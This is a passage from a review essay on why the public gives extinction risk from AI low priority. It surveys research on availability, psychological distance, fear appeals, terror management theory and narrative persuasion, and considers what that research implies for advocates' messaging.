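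Later research gave less support to another demonstration from the same paper. Most people thought that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, though it is more often the third. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to the fact that it is easier to think of words by their first letter. They had tested five letters, all more common in third place. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a broader selection in 1998, ease of recall predicted people's answers poorly, so availability, though a real effect, does not explain every mistake about frequency.

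The availability argument is that people neglect existential risks because they have no examples to remember. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) mention it as a standard explanation in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, but it fits the polls rather badly. In YouGov's 2023 survey, many Americans thought that an AI catastrophe, or even an alien invasion, could well wipe out humanity, although neither has ever happened. Films could be supplying the missing examples. If so, availability is already raising belief in an AI catastrophe, and something else must explain why people give it low priority.

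An experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues in 1985 suggests that how easily people can picture a danger also affects how likely they think it is. Students read about an invented disease and imagined catching it. Imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches, made them think they were more likely to catch it, while imagining symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, made them think they were less likely to. An advocate who asks an audience to imagine being outwitted by an unimaginably clever machine might likewise make the danger seem less likely. However, the experiment was small and concerned an illness that a student might plausibly catch.

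In a 2006 paper, Elke Weber argued that global warming did not yet frighten people because most of them had never experienced a climate disaster. People can learn about a danger from a description, such as a forecast, or by living through it, and in her view experience causes fear in a way that description does not.

In a 2004 experiment by Weber, Ralph Hertwig and others, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. When they could read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, much as people buy insurance. Other students had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching what came up, and only 28% of them took the certain loss. Most pressed the buttons just a few times, and an outcome with a 10% chance has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of not appearing in seven draws. People who have never seen the bad outcome act as if it did not exist. Dirk Wulff and colleagues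 confirmed the difference in 2018 with more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, and found that small samples were its largest cause.

Nobody has experienced human extinction, so anyone who relies on experience will treat the risk as zero. But people who read or hear about extinction are learning from a description, and in these experiments people who read descriptions gave rare disasters more weight. The bets therefore support only the half of Weber's argument about experience. Choices over a few points cannot test the other half, that descriptions fail because they do not frighten people.

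### Psychological distance

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or are distant in time, space or social terms. In one standard test, people choose between a concrete and an abstract description of an everyday act, such as "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house" for locking a door. In Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiments, people who imagined acting next year favoured abstract descriptions more than people who imagined acting tomorrow.

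Campaigners have concluded from this theory that they should make a danger feel close. The experiment alone does not justify that, because it measures people's choice of words. It would also have to be true that people see the danger as distant, that this makes them less willing to act, and that a message can change how distant it seems.

Climate change is the best-studied case, and there the link between seeing a harm as close and acting on it looks weak. A British survey by Alexa Spence and colleagues in 2012 found that people who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious harm in developing countries were also more willing to act, which is the opposite of what the advice to make climate change seem closer assumes. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2023 and concluded that researchers had overestimated the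 problem of climate change seeming distant. Most people in opinion polls already believed that it was happening now and near them, and experiments that made it seem closer did not reliably lead to more action.

AI could be different, since people can't yet see an AI takeover the way they can see a flood. But the climate studies show that people can feel psychologically close to a danger and still give other concerns priority.

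### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years after the last figure. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. About two thirds of the participants guessed less than a tenth of that. Later researchers have found the same bias many times, including among highly educated people.

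Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public over AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that this bias is one reason warnings of extinction fail. They think scenarios in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems feel unrealistic to people who have no intuition for compounding. They also blame people's avoidance of thoughts of death, which later experiments on fear address directly. Their evidence on growth comes from the older work on numbers, and they did not test whether people who understand exponential growth better worry more about AI.

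The closest thing to such a test is a 2020 study by Joris Lammers and colleagues, which found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus infections were multiplying and that correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing. This is better evidence than most of the other explanations have, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and support for a policy changed with it. But newspapers printed case counts every day, and people agreed that more cases were bad. AI progress has no single count like this, and people who grasp how fast it is going may expect benefits, such as cures for diseases, rather than harm.

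### Whether extinction is worse than a catastrophe that kills most people

Another possibility is that people understand the size and likelihood of extinction well enough but do not think it is special. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment about this, which Schubert and colleagues adapted into a survey. It has three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
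- C: a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most participants ranked A best and C worst. Those participants then judged which difference was greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. In a population of 8 billion, B kills 6.4 billion more people than A, and C kills another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only those deaths should say that the first difference is greater. But humanity can recover from B and not from C, so C also prevents all the lives that would have followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be 10¹⁶ or more of these, over a million times the number of people who die in B. Parfit thought that the second difference was greater and expected most people to disagree.

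He was right about most people. In a British sample of 1,251, only 23% of those who answered the basic version thought the step from B to C was the greater one, which Schubert and colleagues call finding extinction "uniquely bad". They randomly assigned other participants to different versions:

- The victims were zebras, whose deaths should arouse less sympathy.
- The catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, and killed nobody.
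- The text was the same as in the basic version, but with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover from B and go on to a long future, and that after C it would have none.
- Any survivors' descendants went on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

The researchers repeated the survey with 855 Americans. They also gave two versions of it to Oxford students and to people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

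| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked A best and C worst.*

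In both countries, reminding participants of the long-term future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend not to think about what comes later. The zebra version supports this, as does the sterilisation version in Britain, because both reduce the immediate suffering. In the United States, the sterilisation version had too small an effect to rule out chance. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which fits the idea that the usual answer is a first reaction.

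However, participants who read in bold type that they should remember the long-term consequences can easily guess what the researcher has in mind. Even so, half of the British and three fifths of the Americans kept to the majority view. Some of them presumably think that people who never exist lose nothing, which is a respectable position in moral philosophy, and no reminder would change it. The utopian version goes beyond a reminder because it adds new information, that the future will be wonderful. American participants in a separate study by the same team expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

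It is also unclear how much this moral judgement affects what people do. The judgement was associated with devotion to the cause, but devoted people may have adopted it after reading the arguments of the movement they joined. Someone who thinks killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone still has an excellent reason to prevent nuclear war or an AI takeover. Schubert and colleagues did not measure whether the reminder changed anyone's priorities, support for a policy or willingness to give money.

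### How people rank the prevention of extinction

Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans how important it was to fund work to prevent extinction compared with areas such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 meant much more important. Taken at face value, this means that respondents on average considered funding extinction prevention more important than funding those other areas.

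*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) shows how fragile that impression is. In one sample, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when a different sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. The polls about AI and the midterm elections showed the same pattern.

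People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction. Ranks ran from 1 to 8, and the standard deviation was 2.7, the largest for any of the issues. Random ranking would have given about 2.3. A higher figure is only possible if many people put extinction at or near the top and many others put it at or near the bottom. The average rank of sixth out of eight therefore describes few people's views, and a message could move that average by completely changing the minds of a minority.

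Extinction ranks low even though most people think the risk is real and can be reduced. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median participant in a smaller Chinese sample put it at 15%. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths. In one sample, 92% of Americans said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became the top priority, the median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. For 71% of the Americans, this threshold was higher than their own estimate of the risk.

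An obvious remedy would be to lower the threshold. The researchers borrowed a technique from charity fundraising called unit asking, in which donors first say how much they would give to help one child and then how much to help a group. Unit asking had reliably raised the amounts people offered in the 2024 charity experiments mentioned above. Here, half of 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Then they answered the same question about all of humanity.

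Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, as expected if people had noticed that the world is much bigger than a city. But when participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues, those who had considered the city first gave extinction no significantly higher priority than the others did.

The researchers next gave participants a 10 to 15 minute course on multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, with practice examples such as a volcano that will probably not erupt but could kill thousands. Most participants learned the method, but the course did not change their thresholds or priorities. It lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken the course, and so made extinction seem less urgent by their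 own standards.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but comparing their two experiments gives some reason for doubt. Both used the same scale, from −3 (strongly prioritise the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction). Among participants who received no treatment, the average was +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the teaching experiment, a far larger difference than either treatment produced. The city experiment described extinction as "the entire human population being killed", while the teaching experiment used the word "extinction" with a list of possible causes. The blunter wording may have made the danger feel more real. However, the two groups answered two months apart and were not randomly assigned, so the difference may have another cause.

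### Which explanations hold up

An effect can be real without explaining why people give extinction a low priority. The underestimation of exponential growth and the difference between learning from experience and learning from description are among the best-supported findings in this literature, but neither has an established connection to concern about extinction. There is also good evidence that people respond weakly to numbers and that they neglect the long-term future when judging extinction. On the long-term future, Schubert and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and found the effect of the reminder in two countries.

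The evidence for the identifiable victim effect is much weaker than its fame suggests, and too weak to build a campaign on. There is some evidence of numbing for small groups of victims, but hardly any for catastrophes. The climate evidence suggests that psychological distance is not a general barrier to action. Availability is a real feature of memory, but it doesn't easily explain why people neglect AI risk, because many already say that AI could kill everyone.

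Coleman and colleagues' experiments are a problem for any explanation based only on people misjudging the size or odds of the danger. If misjudgement were the only cause, correcting it should have changed the priority people gave the danger at least a little. A simpler possibility, which Coleman and colleagues raised but did not examine closely, is that many people think those who are ill or poor today should be helped first. They also did not test whether people respond more to one concrete route to extinction than to extinction in general. That comparison would most directly test the idea that the danger is too abstract, and the classic experiments on birds, children and bets are not a substitute for it.

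## Experiments on fear and on the belief that action can work

A person can believe that AI might kill everyone, be frightened by it and still do nothing, because nothing they could do seems likely to help. Someone who fears lung cancer can stop smoking, but what someone who fears AI should do is much less obvious. Psychologists call the missing belief efficacy and divide it into response efficacy, the belief that an action would work, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can take it. They have mostly studied it through fear appeals, messages that try to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat.

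### Witte's model of fear

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes as one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. In this model, people who see a frightening message make two judgements, one after the other.

People first judge the threat. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains, this means judging both severity, or how bad the harm would be, and susceptibility, or how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they lose interest and go no further. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge efficacy. Those who think that the recommended action would work, and that they can take it, try to deal with the danger, which Witte called danger control. Those who think the action is useless or beyond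 them stay afraid and try to deal with the fear instead, which is fear control. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or turn against whoever brought it up. A message that conveys high threat and low efficacy could therefore do worse than no message.

The idea that fear can backfire is older than the model. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces it to Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who in 1953 described three defensive reactions to a topic that makes people anxious: their attention wanders, they become aggressive towards the speaker, or they forget or play down what they heard.

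In this model, someone who ignores a warning about extinction from AI may have stopped at the first judgement, because the danger seems unreal, or at the second, because it seems real but hopeless. Both people give extinction the same low priority in a poll, but they need different messages. The first needs a better reason to take the threat seriously, while a more frightening story would only make the second avoid the subject more.

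### Meta-analyses of fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of these predictions. It combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study compared a group that saw a frightening message with a group that saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The researchers averaged whichever of attitudes, intentions and behaviour each study had measured.

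The average effect was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At that size, the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is modest but fairly dependable, and the researchers found no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

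| Type of comparison | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
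| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

*Results from Tannenbaum and colleagues.*

The evidence only partly supports Witte's model. Fear messages that told people what would work, or that they could do it, had about twice the effect of messages that said neither, but even those still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire on average and found none.

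This does not show that a hopeless message is harmless. A leaflet that doesn't mention efficacy can still reach readers who already believe they can do something that works, since smokers know that quitting would help and most people know how to get a vaccine. The 154 samples without an efficacy statement therefore include many people who knew what to do, unlike most readers of an article about AI takeover.

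The efficacy comparison also has a weakness, because it is mostly between studies that differed in topic and audience too. Some experiments varied efficacy directly, but their results conflict. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment on anti-smoking messages, with more than 550 people, fear had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). This is almost exactly what Witte would expect, except that fear did not backfire when efficacy was low. In Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise, fear worked best with no efficacy message (1.42) and had no effect alongside a message about self-efficacy (−0.11). Each of those groups had only 40 women, so Wong and Cappella's experiment deserves more weight.

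The evidence doesn't settle whether a message can be too frightening. On average, high fear did no better than moderate fear, and Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that beyond a certain point extra fear neither helps nor harms. But with only 21 samples, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a harmful effect as large as the overall benefit of fear appeals.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute that continued after 2015, in which critics such as Gerjo Kok hold that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers behind the 2015 meta-analysis, also did not recommend relying on fear alone. She said that teaching people the skills they need to change would probably work better in most contexts, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes,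 behaviors after all* (2015).

It is also harder to change what people do than what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference. One reason may be that fear does not lead to any particular action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who argued that the onset of fear does not by itself predict whether someone will sell their shares, check the weather forecast or run.

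### Why extinction differs from smoking

Of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis, 202 were about health. Most health messages ask people to protect themselves, for example by wearing a seat belt or having a cancer test. Those choices make a real difference to the person who makes them, but nobody can protect themselves from extinction separately from everyone else.

The few studies on the environment and society had an average effect close to the rest, which is mildly encouraging, but the confidence interval runs from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation. Powell (1965) more directly compared threats to the listener, to the listener's family and to the nation. The effects of stronger fear were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. Each comparison involved fewer than thirty people, all men, so the experiment can't establish that people in general respond to danger to their families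 and ignore danger to their country.

Efficacy is also more complicated when the response is political. A smoker has to believe that quitting helps and that they can quit. A voter who is worried about AI has to believe that some policy would make it safer, that a government would adopt and enforce that policy, and that their own vote, letter or donation makes this more likely. Doubt about any of these is enough to make action seem pointless.

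Most Americans in Coleman and colleagues' research thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, but many adults in AP-NORC's September poll trusted neither party on AI. These results suggest that people can believe humanity is able to solve a problem but have no confidence that their government will, or that they could influence what it does.

Whether that makes action irrational depends on whose safety a person counts. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, that a treaty would halve this, and that one letter to a senator makes the treaty more likely by one in a million. The letter lowers the writer's own chance of being killed by one in 40 million, which hardly justifies sending it. Across 8 billion people, the same letter saves 200 lives on average. An appeal to self-preservation, the usual basis of a health campaign, therefore gives people almost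 no reason to write, while an appeal to the good of humanity gives them a strong one. But the appeal to humanity depends on people caring in proportion to the number of lives at stake, which they mostly do not.

References to *The Terminator* convey a severe threat in a word or two, but the heroine's solution is to blow up a laboratory, so an advocate would have to suggest a different action.

### A climate experiment in 63 countries

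Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because one person's effort has little effect on the outcome. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They then measured four things:

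- belief in climate change, on a scale from 0 to 100;
- support for policies such as carbon taxes, on the same kind of scale;
- willingness to share a fact on social media about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions;
- effort on a tedious task in which participants searched for particular combinations of digits, with a real tree planted for each page they finished, up to eight.

No message did best on more than one of these outcomes, and none increased the number of trees. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points. Asking people to write a letter about what they are doing for the climate, for a child to read in the future, raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. The gloomy message, which described the consequences of climate change to make people feel bad, increased willingness to share by 12.1%, by far the largest effect in the experiment.

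The gloomy message was one of several that reduced tree planting. It also reduced policy support among people whose belief in climate change was initially low or moderate, up to about 65 on the scale, even though it made some of the same people more willing to share. Ranking the messages by sharing alone would have put it first and hidden this loss of support.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of harm may have made planting a tree seem futile, which fits Witte's model. They also note that the messages that reduced planting took the longest to complete, and participants may have had limited time for the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, but five of the other messages now appeared to increase planting. The task came last in the survey, so it measures patience with the survey at least as much as commitment to the climate.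 About half of the participants also completed all eight pages, which left them no room to do more.

The result for policy support is harder to explain this way, since answering those questions took pessimists no longer than optimists. But the researchers had to estimate what people believed before reading the message, which adds some uncertainty. If the pattern also holds for AI, it could matter more there than for the climate. Average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, so doubters were a small part of the audience, while Americans disagree widely about whether AI could destroy humanity.

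One of the other messages argued that people can succeed by acting together, and it increased policy support among people with moderate to high belief. But each participant received only one message, so the experiment cannot show whether a gloomy message followed by a reason for confidence would have done better than either alone. The organisers had also asked for messages of about five minutes or less, so the results may not apply to a two-hour climate film.

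Although the earlier tournament found no effect on tree planting, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later one of the same kind, identified messages that did motivate action. Feedback on a person's own carbon footprint, which environmental agencies often recommend, was not among them.

Experts were also poor at predicting these effects. In a linked study, behavioural scientists predicted the messages' effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on behaviour compared with simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. This is a reason to be cautious about confident advice on whether to mention *The Terminator*.

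### Fear and hope in articles about AI

Johanna Roniger ran a similar comparison on AI for a master's dissertation at Oxford, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or if the systems escaped control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

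Fear did most to convince people of the danger. Readers of the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI highest, followed by readers of the mixed and hopeful articles. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also only a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

Support for regulation followed a different order. Roniger asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group, and average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article. But the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the study is good evidence that reading about the risk raised support and only weak evidence that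 hope raised it most.

Readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article produced less fear, but it probably made up for this because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. This is close to Witte's account, in which people need both a threat and a response they believe in.

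The fearful article did best at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development, which campaigners had proposed in 2023. Feelings of hope reduced support for a pause. This makes sense if readers see a pause as an emergency measure, since learning that researchers are making good progress on safety gives them less reason to want one. Regulation appeals to people who think the problem is manageable, while a pause appeals to people who fear it is not. An advocate would therefore need to decide which policy to promote before choosing a tone.

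Both the fearful and the hopeful article also made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the following six months. Roniger did not check whether they did.

The study has limitations, several of which Roniger acknowledged. It used only one article of each kind, so the differences could come from some other feature of the text. Roniger tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes a few chance findings likely. The efficacy explanation has weaker support than the main results, because the experiment randomly assigned articles, not beliefs about regulation. People who trust the government may both expect regulation to work and support it, whatever they read. A stronger test would give everyone the same description of the danger and vary only the evidence that regulation can work.

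### Whether reminders of death make people reject a warning

Even a perfect explanation of what to do might fail if people cannot bear to think about extinction, a barrier that Trippenbach and colleagues call "mortality avoidance". The idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die by attaching themselves to things that will outlast them, such as their culture. According to the theory, people who are reminded of death first push the thought away and later defend their culture and self-esteem more strongly.

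The classic evidence is a 1994 experiment by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues, in which American participants wrote about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Hundreds of similar studies followed, and a 2010 meta-analysis found an average effect of about d = 0.8, nearly three times the average for fear appeals.

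*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat the 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories designed their own version from the published article, and the others followed a procedure the team had developed with advice from several of the original researchers. The team had hoped to learn whether expert advice helps a replication succeed, but could not, because neither version reproduced the original effect. The final estimate of the effect size was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

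Defenders of the theory objected to the study's timing and its analysis. The study took place around the 2016 presidential election, when American patriotism was an unusually charged subject, and one of the original researchers had told the team that they personally would not run it then. Armand Chatard and colleagues argued that the team's own plan required at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory, and they found a significant effect when they dropped the laboratories that fell short.

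Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues tested that objection in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* by analysing the data in all 45 ways the inclusion rules allowed. In 43 analyses, the evidence was against the effect. The other two favoured it by odds of only 1.5 and 1.7 to one, and each used less than half the data. Chatard's strictest selection kept only about a tenth of the participants, too few for a conclusive result.

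One failed replication cannot refute hundreds of studies. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 of them, concluded that some of the effects are real, but that many may be spurious and most of the studies were too small. It advised future researchers to expect a correlation of 0.18 (a d of about 0.37), which is less than half the earlier average. There is also good evidence that writing about death keeps it on people's minds. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found this in 22 laboratories in 11 countries, using word puzzles such as "COFF_ _", which can be completed as "coffee" or "coffin". They did not test whether people who are thinking about death then become defensive.

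None of this is direct evidence about warnings. Preferring a patriotic essay is very different from rejecting an article on AI, and most of the classic experiments asked people to imagine their own death, not everyone's. Extinction would also destroy the culture that is supposed to console people, so it is unclear what the theory should predict in that case.

Fear appeals provide a more relevant test, because people in 89 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis saw messages that explicitly mentioned death. The researchers tested three predictions from terror management theory about when mentioning death should make a message more or less effective, and the data supported none of them. However, when studies measured results on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not, which is the direction the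 theory predicts. The confidence intervals only just overlap, so the difference may be real, although the two sets of messages also differed in topic. Even if messages about death are less effective, they still persuaded people, so this result does not show that people reject them.

Roniger's results suggest the same. The fearful article raised readers' estimates of the risk of extinction more than either of the other articles did. If thoughts of death made people refuse to consider extinction, it should have lowered those estimates or left them unchanged. Readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, perhaps because they were somewhat defensive, or because they were suspicious of an article that mentioned only the bad news.

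## Experiments on whether stories persuade better than facts

The frightening article in Roniger's study raised people's estimates of AI risk through explanation and argument. An advocate who brings up *The Terminator* hopes that a story will persuade people more than these do. Dozens of experiments have tested whether stories persuade people, mostly on subjects such as cancer screening and prejudice. Fewer have compared a story with a factual message that had the same content, which is the fairer test.

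### How a story might persuade

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that a good story absorbs people so completely that they lose track of their surroundings, an effect they called transportation. An absorbed reader has little attention left for disputing the story's claims, and stopping to do so would interrupt the story. The story also leaves vivid images, which the reader may later remember much like things they had seen.

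In one of Green and Brock's experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed they were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied, for example that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. More absorbed readers also marked fewer passages when asked to circle anything that rang false. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

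The researchers measured absorption but did not control it, which weakens their result. People who already feared psychiatric patients may have become absorbed in the story more easily. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a story with a factual message. People who got the story felt more absorbed, but absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the 0.14 standard deviations by which stories were more persuasive. This is a rough estimate, since only about half the studies measured absorption, but it suggests that most of the advantage comes from something else.

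### Stories compared with silence and with facts

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined studies that compared people who had encountered a story with people who had not. This comparison makes stories look more persuasive than a comparison with another message would. The correlation between encountering a story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, equivalent to differences of 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations. The behaviour figure is the highest but also the least certain, because it comes from five studies with 978 people.

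*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a larger review, covering 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 people. It included only films, television, radio and podcasts, so it is more relevant to *The Terminator*. It also kept the two kinds of comparison separate.

| Meta-analysis | What the other group received | Advantage of the story, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
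|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | Nothing, or an unrelated message | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | A factual message with the same content | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |
| Oschatz and Marker | A factual message | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |

*Average effects across all the outcomes measured, immediately or later for Rahmani and colleagues, and immediately for Oschatz and Marker.*

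The first row is close to the average effect of fear appeals, so stories clearly can persuade. The second row is nearly as large, but it is probably unreliable, because it rests on only 14 comparisons and has a wide confidence interval. Taken literally, it would mean that factual messages barely work. Oschatz and Marker's figure is more precise, but all but two of their studies were about health. A third review, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, combined 25 studies and had a similar result, a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. In that review, audio and video stories had a reliable effect, and printed ones did not.

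Stories have the smallest advantage over facts in changing what people believe. Oschatz and Marker estimated the advantage at 0.02 standard deviations for beliefs, 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions. Rahmani and colleagues put it at 0.008 for beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. These reviews differ on attitudes, but none gives much reason to think that a story is better than an explanation at convincing someone that a risk is real.

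The evidence is thinnest on priority, meaning how important people consider an issue, which is also the outcome on which AI does worst in the polls. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies that measured a story's effect on priority, and none of them compared a story with facts. The average effect was 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.46.

Facts also did better than stories in three experiments on political persuasion with 76,977 participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots try to change the opinions of British adults on 707 political issues. They randomly varied whether the chatbots were told to use stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, supply facts and evidence, or follow another strategy. The instruction to use facts worked best and moved opinions by 10.6 points out of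 100. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. The second-best strategy moved them by 9.7, so storytelling was at least 0.9 points behind facts.

A few paragraphs of storytelling in a chat window are a poor substitute for a film, so this experiment is better evidence about conversations than about films. It also doesn't show that true facts persuaded people better than stories, because the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

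The biggest advantage of stories may be that people are more willing to read or watch them. Almost all these experiments miss this because the researcher chooses what participants read or watch, whereas people at home can turn it off. Rahmani and colleagues point out that participants in several studies enjoyed stories more than factual versions, but that none of the story-versus-fact comparisons let people choose whether to watch. If a film and a lecture are equally persuasive and a thousand times as many people watch the film, the film changes far more minds. However, the average effect of stories was 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories and only 0.11 in field experiments, where people encounter stories in more natural conditions. The field estimate was not clearly different from zero.

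### How long the effects last

Psychologists usually expect persuasion to fade, but fiction might be an exception because of the sleeper effect. People may discount a claim because it comes from an unreliable source, then forget the source and remember the claim. A viewer who dismissed an idea as "just a film" could come to believe it later.

In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) tested whether false claims in fiction change readers' beliefs. Of 81 people in Cologne, 58 read a story about a student's staged kidnapping. Its characters make 16 factual claims, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 people read a story that mentioned none of these subjects. Half of the participants rated the claims immediately and the other half two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, the false claims reduced agreement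 with the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks.

This is the best-known evidence that fiction grows more persuasive with time, but it is weak. A different group of only 29 people who had read the kidnapping story answered at each point. The increase of 0.27 points has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain it. Appel and Richter's own test was statistically significant because it compared false claims with true ones, and agreement with the true ones had moved slightly in the opposite direction.

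Later research does not support a general sleeper effect. In the studies that Oschatz and Marker combined, stories had an advantage over factual messages of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 at follow-up, about two months later on average. The advantage did not grow significantly, and it could persist even if both kinds of message lost their effect at the same rate. Rahmani and colleagues found that stories still had an average effect of 0.20 after a delay, but the effect shrank in almost all the studies that measured it in both the short and long term.

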